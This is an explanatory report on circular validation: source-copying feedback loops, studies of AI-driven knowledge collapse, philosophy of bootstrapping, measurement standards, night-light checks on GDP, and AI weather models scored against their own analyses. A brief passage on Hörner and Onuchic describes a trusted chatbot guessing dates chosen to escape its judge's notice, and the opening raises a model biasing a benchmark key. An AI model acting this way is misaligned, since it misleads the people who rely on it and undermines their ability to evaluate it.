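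After correcting the answer key, the benchmark's owners should regrade every model and keep the old key available. It would be suspicious if the corrections helped only the model that suggested them, or related models. But unequal gains don't prove that the model biased the key, because the best model will often be the one that was right when the key was wrong. To distinguish bias from better answers, an outside expert has to check whether each correction would be accepted if a weaker rival had proposed it.

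## When trust increases the source's influence on the record

So far we have assumed that the contaminated share stays fixed while people check the source. In practice, a librarian is more likely to copy from an almanac she trusts. Copying makes the almanac match more of her gazetteer, which gives her and her readers more reason to trust it.

The trust formula and threshold example below, and the numbers calculated from them, are original illustrations. They show what follows from simple assumptions and don't describe any real source.

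### Letting the copying grow with trust

Suppose the contaminated share is proportional to trust, so that λ = κT. The constant κ is the share of entries that the librarian would copy from an almanac she trusted completely. After each edition of the gazetteer, readers check the almanac again and set their trust equal to the new agreement rate.

Take an almanac that is right 80% of the time and starts with a trust of 0.80. If κ is 0.9, the librarian copies 72% of her entries, and the almanac then matches 94.4% of the gazetteer. Readers raise their trust to 0.944, so she copies 85% of the next edition, and the score rises to 97.0%. It stops just below 97.6%, where the trust leads to exactly as much copying as it takes to sustain that trust. Putting λ = κT and T = g into the agreement formula gives this resting point:

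T = a/(1 − κ(1 − a))

| Accuracy (a) | Trust if κ = 0 | Trust if κ = 0.5 | Trust if κ = 0.9 | Trust if κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 |

With κ = 0.9, an almanac that is right 80% of the time ends up less than seven points ahead in trust of one that is right half the time. With κ = 1, an almanac with any accuracy above zero eventually becomes fully trusted, and accuracy affects only how quickly. Distrust falls by 80% each round for an almanac that is right 80% of the time, but takes 69 rounds to halve for one that is right 1% of the time.

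In this version, the starting level of trust does not affect the final level. A source can also lose its reputation, though slowly. If the 80% almanac became wrong about everything, with κ still at 0.9, trust in it would take seven rounds to fall below one half.

Readers who knew κ could infer accuracy from trust, but κ is as hard to observe as λ. For a chatbot, even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't reveal κ. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. The article repeats the chatbot's answer, but a detector would correctly classify the text as human-written.

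### Why hiding errors has the same effect

This is the formula for the phone seller's score in the section on missing errors, with accuracy in place of honesty and κ in place of 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that somebody detects a lie. If κ is 0.7, the trust in an almanac that is right half the time is 77%. The seller got the same score when he was honest about half of his faulty phones and people caught 30% of his lies.

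In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, an undetected lie leaves the seller's score unchanged. On average, he would do equally well if the platform counted each undetected lie as a check that he passes with a probability equal to his current score. For example, if 77% of his checks match, adding a hundred more of which 77 match keeps his score at 77%.

In the library, a false claim matches with probability κT. This is equivalent to a share κ of the almanac's errors passing at the same rate as its claims already do, while the rest always fail. Both sources therefore lose no reputation from 70% of their errors, the almanac because the librarian's copying offsets them and the other source because nobody records them.

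An undetected lie about a phone is missing from the seller's record, but a false population figure in the gazetteer also misleads readers who have never seen the almanac. It counts against any rival that printed the correct figure, too.

### When editors adopt a source all at once

Editors often treat a source as either reliable or unreliable. Suppose the librarian copies 10% of her entries from the almanac when trust in it is below 0.85, and 90% when trust is 0.85 or higher.

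| Accuracy | Resting point with little copying | Resting point with heavy copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The 80% almanac can settle at 0.82 or at 0.98. Two libraries could own the same almanac and hold opposite opinions of it, each confirmed by the library's own checks. An almanac must be right at least 83% of the time to reach the upper state without help, but it could stay there with an accuracy of zero. It would still match the 90% of entries that the librarian copied, which keeps it above the threshold as long as she copies each new edition.

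An almanac can also enter the upper state by luck. If readers check only 100 entries at a time, the 80% almanac has about a one in four chance of matching 85 or more while it is in the lower state. Once in the upper state, it has almost no chance of leaving. An almanac that is always wrong has about a 4% chance of leaving the upper state at each round of checks, so it would eventually leave.

An almanac that is never right can keep its position because the librarian copies 90% of her entries from it but requires only 85% to match. If she never copied more than 80%, the almanac would have to be right at least a quarter of the time to keep it.

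Both examples also assume that she copies true and false claims at the same rate and that her other entries are correct. More importantly, they assume that readers learn about the almanac only from the gazetteer and take the score at face value. Several published models relax one of these last two assumptions, and they differ most in how much access people have to the truth.

### When everyone keeps measuring the truth

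People have the best access to new evidence in the model from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), where a group of people and an AI adviser try to estimate some quantity and each person takes a fresh measurement in every round. People tell the AI what they believe, it combines their answers, and everyone updates on its summary. They treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier. Each person therefore counts their own beliefs twice and reports a more confident belief to the AI, which everyone counts again through the next summary.

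Let *n* be the number of people, *u* the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and *v* the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the old evidence by *nuv*. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a value that depends heavily on its early errors.

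With 100 people and weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 20 trips, the group's first reports have about 45 times their original weight. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 1.1, and all 15 settled on a false value. They also point out that people tend to give each member less weight as a group gets larger, so weights just above 0.1 may be harder to reach than they sound.

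The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with GPT models, looking mainly at ideas about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in the diversity of users' ideas bent downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They describe this as early-stage evidence, and it can't show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate, because people can also converge on the truth.

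If double counting causes the problem, keeping track of where reports came from should help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulation where an AI's confidence raises people's trust, and higher trust leads more people to repeat its reports without adding evidence. Training language models to give less weight to inherited reports reduced three measures of error by averages of 65% to 91%. The woman in the library couldn't use this remedy, because she couldn't tell from the gazetteer which entries came from the almanac.

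### When the truth costs more than the AI's answer

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a model in which people can also reach the truth, but have to pay for it. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or less for an AI sample that excludes everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples. None of the AI's samples are false, but the estimate misleads people, as the mushroom pickers' record does, because of what is left out.

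Peterson measured how far public knowledge was from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI's samples were full price, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

People in this model have a reason to resist the narrowing, because they earn more from samples that bring public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable when others neglect them. If people learn quickly which samples earn more, they buy enough full-price ones to offset much of the discount. The narrowing gets steadily worse only if each new generation mistakes existing public knowledge for the full range of what there is to know. Otherwise the tails become thinner, but the narrowing stops. The model simulates 25 people, so the distances illustrate how the process works but don't predict its size.

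### When people stop adding to the record

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a setting where the truth keeps changing and only human effort can keep up with it. People produce general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, such as when a software engineer fixes a rare bug and then explains the solution online. If an AI fixes the bug, the engineer has less reason to investigate it and other engineers lose the explanation, even if the AI's advice is perfectly honest and accurate.

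How far knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If effort responds more strongly, there can be two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, with a tipping point between them, as in the threshold example. If the AI's advice becomes accurate enough, only the state with no general knowledge remains.

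A drop in independent entries could raise λ even if nobody copied more. Suppose census clerks used to supply nine independent entries for each one that the librarian copied, and now supply only one. The contaminated share rises from 10% to 50%. The economists cite studies that found less activity on the programming site Stack Overflow and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the original paper does not measure how strongly effort responds, although the collapse depends on it. It also argues that the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is becoming harder to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated this second objection with an extension in which AI generates some knowledge. In that extension, society can still fall into the worse state, but it keeps some general knowledge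 when it does.

People have the least access to the truth in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where each person gets only one noisy observation, at the start. They then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with an AI's summary, while the AI retrains on the beliefs it has helped to shape.

Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is five times as likely to be linked to any given member of their own group as to any given outsider. Under the model's equations, the majority's observations get 76% of the weight in the final consensus even without an AI, although they should get only 67%. An AI that closely follows current beliefs picks up this imbalance and passes it back to everyone.

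The main result is that if the AI updates too quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus across the whole range of plausible social networks and levels of reliance on AI. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. Even with fast updating, a developer who knew exactly how the groups mixed might find weights that helped. Separate AIs for different subjects, each trained on the group with first-hand information, always do better than no AI, but this assumes that somebody knows which group has that information.

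### How people's own knowledge affects the errors they see

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who has some information of her own. Suppose an archivist asks two chatbots when an undated letter was written. Before she examines the letter, any date from 1800 to 1900 is equally likely, but she can use the paper it's written on to date it to within 20 years either way. One chatbot can look up the date in a catalogue, while the other has to guess. She wants to choose the informed one, and each chatbot's training rewards it for being chosen.

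In the best equilibrium for the archivist, the informed chatbot gives the true date. She can rule out the guess 65% of the time because it doesn't fit the paper. When both dates fit, she has an even chance of choosing correctly, so she is right 83% of the time overall. If she could date the paper only to within 50 years, she would be right 67% of the time.

Her knowledge also makes dates near the middle safer guesses for the uninformed chatbot. A guess of 1850 fits her estimate 40% of the time, but a guess of 1900 fits only 20% of the time. If she trusts the two chatbots equally, she can remove this advantage by tending to choose the more unusual date when both fit. But suppose she starts out thinking that one chatbot is twice as likely as the other to be informed. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic describe, the more trusted chatbot guesses only dates between 1825 and 1875 when it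 has no catalogue. Her trust therefore leads it to make errors that she is less likely to notice.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found in a model of the news media that outlets slant their reports towards what audiences already believe, especially when audiences have few other sources of information. The archivist's estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on either chatbot. If she had learned how to date paper from the chatbot she trusts, its mistakes would agree with her estimate more often.

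### What can break the loop

A ship that runs aground is evidence about the depth of a harbour, whatever depth the gazetteer lists. Suppose events like this settle a share *f* of all checks on the almanac, and the gazetteer settles the rest. In the threshold example, an almanac that is always wrong loses its high position once *f* exceeds about 6%. That figure rises to about 22% for an almanac that is right half the time, and to about 72% for one that is right 80% of the time. Failures in the world can therefore expose a terrible source fairly easily but leave a mediocre one in place. A shipwreck probably affects trust more than an ordinary mismatch, which would lower all three figures. But many claims, such as the population of a distant town, never cause a visible failure.

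People also have to investigate for themselves after a failure. Rogers' paradox is the finding that low-effort copying can spread through a population without making it better off on average, because copiers depend on others to notice when the world has changed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI. The paradox remained unless people could learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed.

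Rivals have a financial reason to look for errors, as do the people in Peterson's model who profit from neglected ideas. But a rival can't use the gazetteer to prove its case if the librarian copied the disputed entry from the almanac, so it has to pay for other evidence, such as a new count of the town. Even then, the almanac may keep its reputation. Suppose the 80% almanac is in its upper state and a rival exposes half of its copied errors. If the librarian corrected them, the almanac's score would fall from 98% to 89%, which is still above the threshold.

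A scandal can lower trust much faster. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, each detected lie reduces trust by the same percentage. If that were 10%, one lie would reduce trust from 0.98 to 0.88, and a second soon afterwards would reduce it to 0.79. The librarian would then stop relying on the almanac. If she also replaced most of the copied entries, trust in the 80% almanac would settle at 0.82, whereas an almanac that was right more than 83% of the time would eventually regain its position.

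If she stopped copying but left the old entries in place, the almanac would still match them. Suppose she copied 9,000 of the gazetteer's 10,000 entries. The almanac would score 98% on new checks, so trust would rise again as memories of the scandal faded. She would have to add 26,000 independent entries before the score fell to the threshold.

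## Whether a source can vouch for itself

The woman in the library was comparing two books, even if the librarian had copied much of one from the other. If the librarian had copied every entry, she would in effect have been checking the almanac against itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such a check can ever support a source. It seems worthless, but people cannot check their own eyesight or memory without using eyesight and memory at some point.

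### The gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example in 2000. A driver called Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge indicates, although she has never found out whether it works. In fact it does. Each day she looks at the gauge and reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So this time the reading matches the tank.

On other days the gauge reads "half" or "empty", but she always reaches the same third step. After many days she continues:

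4. The reading has matched the tank every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne never checks the fuel level with a dipstick. She takes it from the gauge she is testing, so a broken gauge would have given her the same perfect record.

Most people feel that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Vogel used the example to challenge reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this theory, step 1 is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and step 2 because the gauge is reliable, whether or not she knows that it is. Step 3 follows logically from the first two. Step 4 adds up the results, and step 5 generalises from a large sample, as scientists routinely do. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning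 bootstrapping.

Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that rejecting the generalisation in step 5 would not be enough. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then a single match would prove it reliable, and she can produce a match with one glance at the gauge.

### Easy knowledge

In 2002, Stewart Cohen argued that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism, to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Cohen calls such knowledge "basic knowledge". Many philosophers accept it in some form, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* names nine of them, including Alston, Goldman and Nozick.

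Cohen imagines a father whose young son asks whether the father's colour vision is any good. The father projects coloured slides on a wall. He sees that the first is red, notes that he believes it is red, and gives himself a point. He does the same for the other slides and ends with a perfect score.

A single look can cause a similar problem. Someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it can't be a white table under a red lamp. She seems to have ruled out that possibility without checking the lighting, which is why Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

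The obvious remedy, requiring people to establish a source's reliability before they learn anything from it, seems to lead to scepticism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes a familiar argument for this conclusion. We would need good reason to think perception reliable before we could trust what we see, but we would have to trust what we see to get that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the puzzle back to the ancient sceptics, who concluded that we should suspend belief. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning will lead to scepticism.

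### What is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne couldn't have lost. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if, before it starts, the investigator

- has no justification for the claim,
- knows that the investigation will not give her justification for rejecting it, and
- knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true, and invent convincing ones, on pain of death, if it is false. He is in fact a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour than he had before, because his order required such stories whether or not the rumour was true.

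Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. A person who checks whether she is conscious can't get the answer "no" either, yet she surely knows she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that she was justified in believing it before she checked, so the first condition fails. Roxanne, by contrast, starts with no justification for trusting her gauge.

Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to rule out no-lose investigations without becoming a sceptic must give up one of two popular ideas. One is that logic always carries justification from premises to conclusion. The other is that a fact can justify someone's belief even if she has no access to it, as the gauge's reliability is supposed to justify Roxanne's belief.

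Jonathan Weisberg offered a different diagnosis in 2010. On his view, the conclusions a person draws from some evidence can't give a further conclusion more support than the evidence itself gave it.

Suppose Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be working or broken, and that a broken gauge would match the tank on one day in five. Ten real matches would raise the odds that it works to almost ten million to one. But she has seen only ten readings, not the tank. If a broken gauge was just as likely to produce those readings, the odds are still even. She can reach the higher odds only by treating her beliefs about the tank as if she had looked inside it.

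Weisberg's rule explains Roxanne's mistake well, but Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a blanket ban on this type of reasoning goes too far. They instead propose modest restrictions that draw on an older debate in the philosophy of science. Clark Glymour had argued there that scientists may use a hypothesis to help test itself, as long as the data could have contradicted it.

By Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant if the temperature does. A student measures two litres of gas at 100 kilopascals and, assuming the law, calculates a constant of 200. If she checks the constant against the same measurement, it is bound to fit. But if she squeezes the gas into one litre, the law predicts 200 kilopascals, and a reading of 170 would count against it. The second test still relies on the law, because she used it to calculate the constant, but the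 law could fail the test.

### Sources that nobody can do without

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, discusses sources that have no independent check. He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source, and he thinks sense perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

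Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the window and a friend wants to check that you are right. She can look too, but then she relies on her own eyes. She can set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph. If she checks a thousand such beliefs in these ways and finds that 97% were true, she has an argument that perception is reliable, but every check relied on perception.

Her premises are about goldfinches, but she takes perception's reliability for granted in practice when she accepts them. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He distinguishes it from plain circular reasoning because "perception is reliable" is not one of her premises.

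Alston argues that her argument can still justify its conclusion. If a normal visual experience is enough to justify a belief about a goldfinch, she doesn't first need a justified belief about eyesight in general. Her premises are then justified, and the inference from them is good. The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person would reject the premises too. Alston also says that although we can justify any one belief, we can't justify every belief we use to support it.

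In a later book, Alston admitted that this gives people less than they wanted. A crystal-ball gazer can say, just as truly, that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. Someone asking which sources to trust wants a way to distinguish eyesight from crystal balls, but people can use this form of argument to defend either.

Philosophers have tried to draw that line in several ways. Crispin Wright holds that everyone is entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. A gas gauge is not one of them, so Roxanne needs evidence for hers. His view matches most people's intuitions about the two cases. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wright seems to show only that trusting perception is sensible in practice, and a sceptic can accept that.

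For Michael Bergmann, a circle is malignant if the person doubts the source or ought to doubt it, because circular reasoning can't restore trust she has already lost. It is benign if she has no doubts and no reason for any. But Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge. She has never found out whether it is reliable, and her ten days of readings still seem worthless as a check on it. Bergmann's distinction helps explain when a person may reasonably go on trusting a source, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular check has given her any more reason to trust it.

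Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* rejects the defence altogether, arguing that the premises of such arguments never pass their justification on to the conclusion. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* takes a middle position that fits this report's other cases better. Using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, and trusting a witness only because he calls himself reliable is dogmatic. But a critical listener can reasonably judge a witness by his own testimony if it is long and detailed.

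Checking a source for internal consistency can reveal errors that vary, but not systematic ones. Long testimony is useful because it gives a listener more chances to notice a contradiction, such as a witness saying he was in two places at once. Perception can also reveal conflicts, since a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Alvin Goldman has suggested that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would produce so many inconsistent beliefs that we would notice. But systematically unreliable eyesight would produce beliefs that are consistent with each other, so we would not detect the problem this way.

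### The experimenters' regress

Scientists face Roxanne's problem whenever an instrument provides the only evidence for what it is supposed to detect. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminium bars to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, which meant that either Weber was wrong or their detectors weren't good enough.

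The sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and described the difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. But to know whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the right answer, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that no experiment could settle the matter by itself and that physicists escaped the circle through social negotiation about whose work to believe.

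Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had better reasons than that. They could test the detectors on something other than gravitational waves. They sent pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their method of analysis picked out the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves would produce a different kind of signal, which his method suited better. Some critics then reanalysed their own data with his method and still found nothing.

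In a more damaging episode, Weber reported that his detector had registered signals at the same moments as one run by a group in Rochester. But the two groups had recorded the time differently, so the "simultaneous" signals were about four hours apart. His procedure had produced matches that a passing wave could not have caused.

Collins could still say, correctly, that physicists had to judge whether a gravitational wave would affect a detector in the same way as an artificial pulse. No single test forced Weber to give up. But each side could also be wrong about things other than the waves, so the reasoning was less circular than Collins's description suggests. When physicists first detected gravitational waves directly in 2015, the signal was far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

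### Thermometers before there was a true thermometer

Early thermometer makers seem to have been in a worse position, because nobody had a reliable thermometer to compare theirs with. Hasok Chang describes how they managed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People trusted the first thermoscopes, which were tubes without a numbered scale, because the liquid generally rose when things felt hotter. Once they trusted the thermoscope, they could use it to correct their sense of touch. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but the liquid in a thermoscope kept there barely moves. People concluded that the cellar's temperature stayed much the same and that they had misjudged it by touch.

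Thermoscopes also helped show that water freezes and boils at fairly steady temperatures. Thermometer makers could mark those two points and divide the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. But liquids expand differently. Where a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads about 44, and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a maker would already need to know the true temperature.

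In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that didn't require one already known to be accurate. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, and the type can't be trusted without further correction. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, where instruments made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

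Regnault, like Roxanne, was comparing a source with itself, but his instruments could have given different readings because he had deliberately varied the glass and the density of the air, neither of which should affect a true temperature. By contrast, a thousand printed copies of an almanac would match however bad the almanac was, since nobody prepared each copy separately.

Even so, Regnault's test could only eliminate candidates. If all air expands unevenly in the same way, air thermometers will agree and all be wrong. From the 1850s, James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, addressed this with a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. They estimated how far the air thermometer departed from it and found the error was small. Their experiments used ordinary thermometers, so this step was circular too. Chang calls the whole process epistemic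 iteration, in which people start from an imperfect standard and use it to build a better one that can correct the first.

### The kilogram that could not be wrong

From 1889 until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder kept in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. Its keepers occasionally compared it with its official copies. By around 1990, after a century, the copies had gained an average of about 50 micrograms relative to it, roughly the mass of a fingerprint.

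The cylinder may have lost material, or the copies may have gained some. Officially, only the copies could have changed mass, because the kilogram was defined as the mass of the cylinder. If someone had filed a gram off the cylinder, its official mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the official mass of everything else would have risen by 0.1%.

The comparisons still showed metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, that at least some of the cylinders were changing, which was one reason to look for a better standard. But they could not show which cylinders had changed, and if all of them had lost the same amount of mass, the comparisons would not have revealed any change.

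Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics. Laboratories can put this definition into practice in two different ways, by balancing an object against an electromagnetic force or by working out the number of atoms in a sphere of silicon. The constant's value can't be wrong, just as the old cylinder couldn't be while it defined the kilogram, but a laboratory's kilogram can be, and now so can the cylinder. The first results from different laboratories differed by more than their stated uncertainties implied, so since 2021 metrologists have used an agreed value based on several of those results while they look for the errors.

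### How much a source must be able to lose

A circular check can correct a source only if some possible result would count against the source. Under Titelbaum's definition, a check either meets this requirement or doesn't, but one that meets it can still be nearly useless. Suppose the king's jester would make a slip on one evening in a hundred if he were inventing his stories. A slip would count against him, so this is no longer a no-lose investigation. But if the king initially thought the rumour 50% likely, an evening without a slip should raise that only to 50.3%. If an inventing jester would slip nine times in ten, the same evening should raise it to 91%.

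The king therefore needs to know how likely a false rumour was to be exposed. That likelihood can differ between kinds of error. Regnault's test, for example, could expose the effect of the glass but not an unevenness in expansion common to all air.

Roxanne could do something similar without a dipstick. Titelbaum had to stipulate that her brother might drive the car or partly fill the tank each day, so that she would learn nothing from the pattern of readings. Without the brother, she could fill the tank, drive two hundred miles and look again. If the gauge still read "full", she would know it was stuck. If the reading had fallen by about the right amount, she would have some reason to trust it. A gauge that always read a quarter of a tank too high could still pass this test, until the car ran out of fuel while the gauge showed a quarter of a tank.

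## Records the source does not control

Roxanne could test her fuel gauge with a dipstick because the gauge's reading can't change how far the fuel comes up the stick. For most other sources, somebody has to find a record that the source can't influence, pay for it, and read it without looking at what the source reported.

### Night lights and official growth figures

Governments calculate their own economic growth, and outsiders can rarely repeat the calculation. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the official figures of 184 countries with the light that satellites recorded at night. Countries usually give off more light as they get richer. Suppose a 10% rise in light goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies. Either autocracies really grow more for the same increase in light, or they report growth that didn't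 happen.

Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. After twenty years, an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%.

An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found that electrification, urbanisation, economic structure and the quality of statistical offices did not explain the gap between autocracies and democracies. Some of these differences could affect how much light a country gains as it grows. A country that is still connecting villages to the grid might gain a lot of light from little growth, and a country that grows by expanding its mines might gain hardly any.

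The pattern of the gap is better evidence. It widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. Martinez says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance* that autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which third parties can check. The excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which nobody else measures, and differences in street lighting would not explain that concentration.

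The method takes the democracies' figures as its baseline. If democracies also overstated their growth by 5%, the true overstatement in autocracies would be about 42%. The method also works much better for averages than for single countries. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* applied the draft's results to China, where light grew by 5.2% a year from 1992 to 2006 and official GDP by 9.4%. That increase in light made GDP growth of up to 7.4% a year plausible. But 7.4% is the top of a wide range, and China could be one of the few countries that fall outside it.

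The check was cheap because the US government had already paid for the satellites, for other reasons. Officials in the 1990s had no reason to expect that anyone would compare their figures with the light from street lamps. Officials now do have reason to expect it, but lighting up a country costs far more than changing a number in a report. Researchers could spoil the check by using the autocracies' own GDP figures to estimate the normal relationship between light and growth, because their formula would then treat the exaggeration as normal.

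### Weather forecasts and the model's own analysis

Forecasting centres can check their forecasts against the weather that follows, but nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so they fill the gaps with an estimate called an analysis. To produce it, a centre runs a computer model to make a short forecast, then adjusts that forecast towards the available observations. The analysis follows the observations where there are many, but largely repeats the model where there are few. A centre that scores the model's forecasts against the analysis in those places is partly comparing the model with itself.

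AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, an analysis of weather since 1950 that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces with its physics-based model. Researchers usually test the AI models against later years of ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires the models' AI components to train only on ERA5 and scores the results against ERA5, while acknowledging that observations constrain some ERA5 variables poorly. The AI models had no part in making ERA5, so this is closer to leakage than to circular validation. Testing on later years ensures that the models haven't copied the answers, but they may have learned ERA5's habitual errors, which the test would not count as errors.

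Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, checked seven AI models' forecasts for India against 458 weather stations. The errors were 15% to 45% larger than when they checked the same forecasts against ERA5. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot and a model forecasts the average for a square many kilometres wide. Station records can also be wrong. The AI models forecast more rain than India's gauges collected, and the researchers think this is most likely because the gauges missed some of the rain.

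The check becomes circular in the strict sense when an AI system also produces the analysis. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) built such a system and scored forecasts against its output. For humidity, every forecast they tried, including ECMWF's physics-based ones, seemed to gain 12 to 24 hours compared with its score against ERA5. At the upper end, a three-day forecast scored about as well as a two-day forecast had against ERA5, a gain that takes about a decade of conventional development. The scores improved because the AI-made analysis was smoother than ERA5 and therefore easier to match, while the forecasts themselves were unchanged. In the extreme case, a system that gave the long-term average as both its forecast and its analysis every day would score perfectly.

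When the researchers scored each forecast against the analysis it had started from, some rankings reversed. Forecasts started from the AI-made analysis had been worse than those started from ERA5, but now appeared up to 20% better on some measures of the upper atmosphere. Scores for pressure patterns were much less affected, because these patterns depend little on the fine detail the system had smoothed away.

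The choice of record can also determine whether AI or physics-based models appear better at forecasting extreme heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2022. The paper uses both ERA5 and the newer analysis from which ECMWF starts its daily forecasts. The two analyses often differed on whether a heat record had been broken. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the newer analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

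Both AI models gave better probabilities of record heat than the physics-based model when checked against the newer analysis, which developers had used to tune them. When checked against ERA5, the physics-based model gave better probabilities three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead. A third AI model, GenCast, was trained only on ERA5. In a separate comparison for 2020, it beat the physics-based model when checked against ERA5 but came last when checked against the newer analysis. Each AI model therefore did best against the kind of record it had learned from.

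Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based model by 10% three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. WeatherGen beat it by 7% and 16% at the same lead times. ECMWF had used readings from these stations in both analyses, so the models had learned from them indirectly. But a thermometer's reading in July 2022 didn't depend on anyone's forecast for that day, and this check needs that independence.

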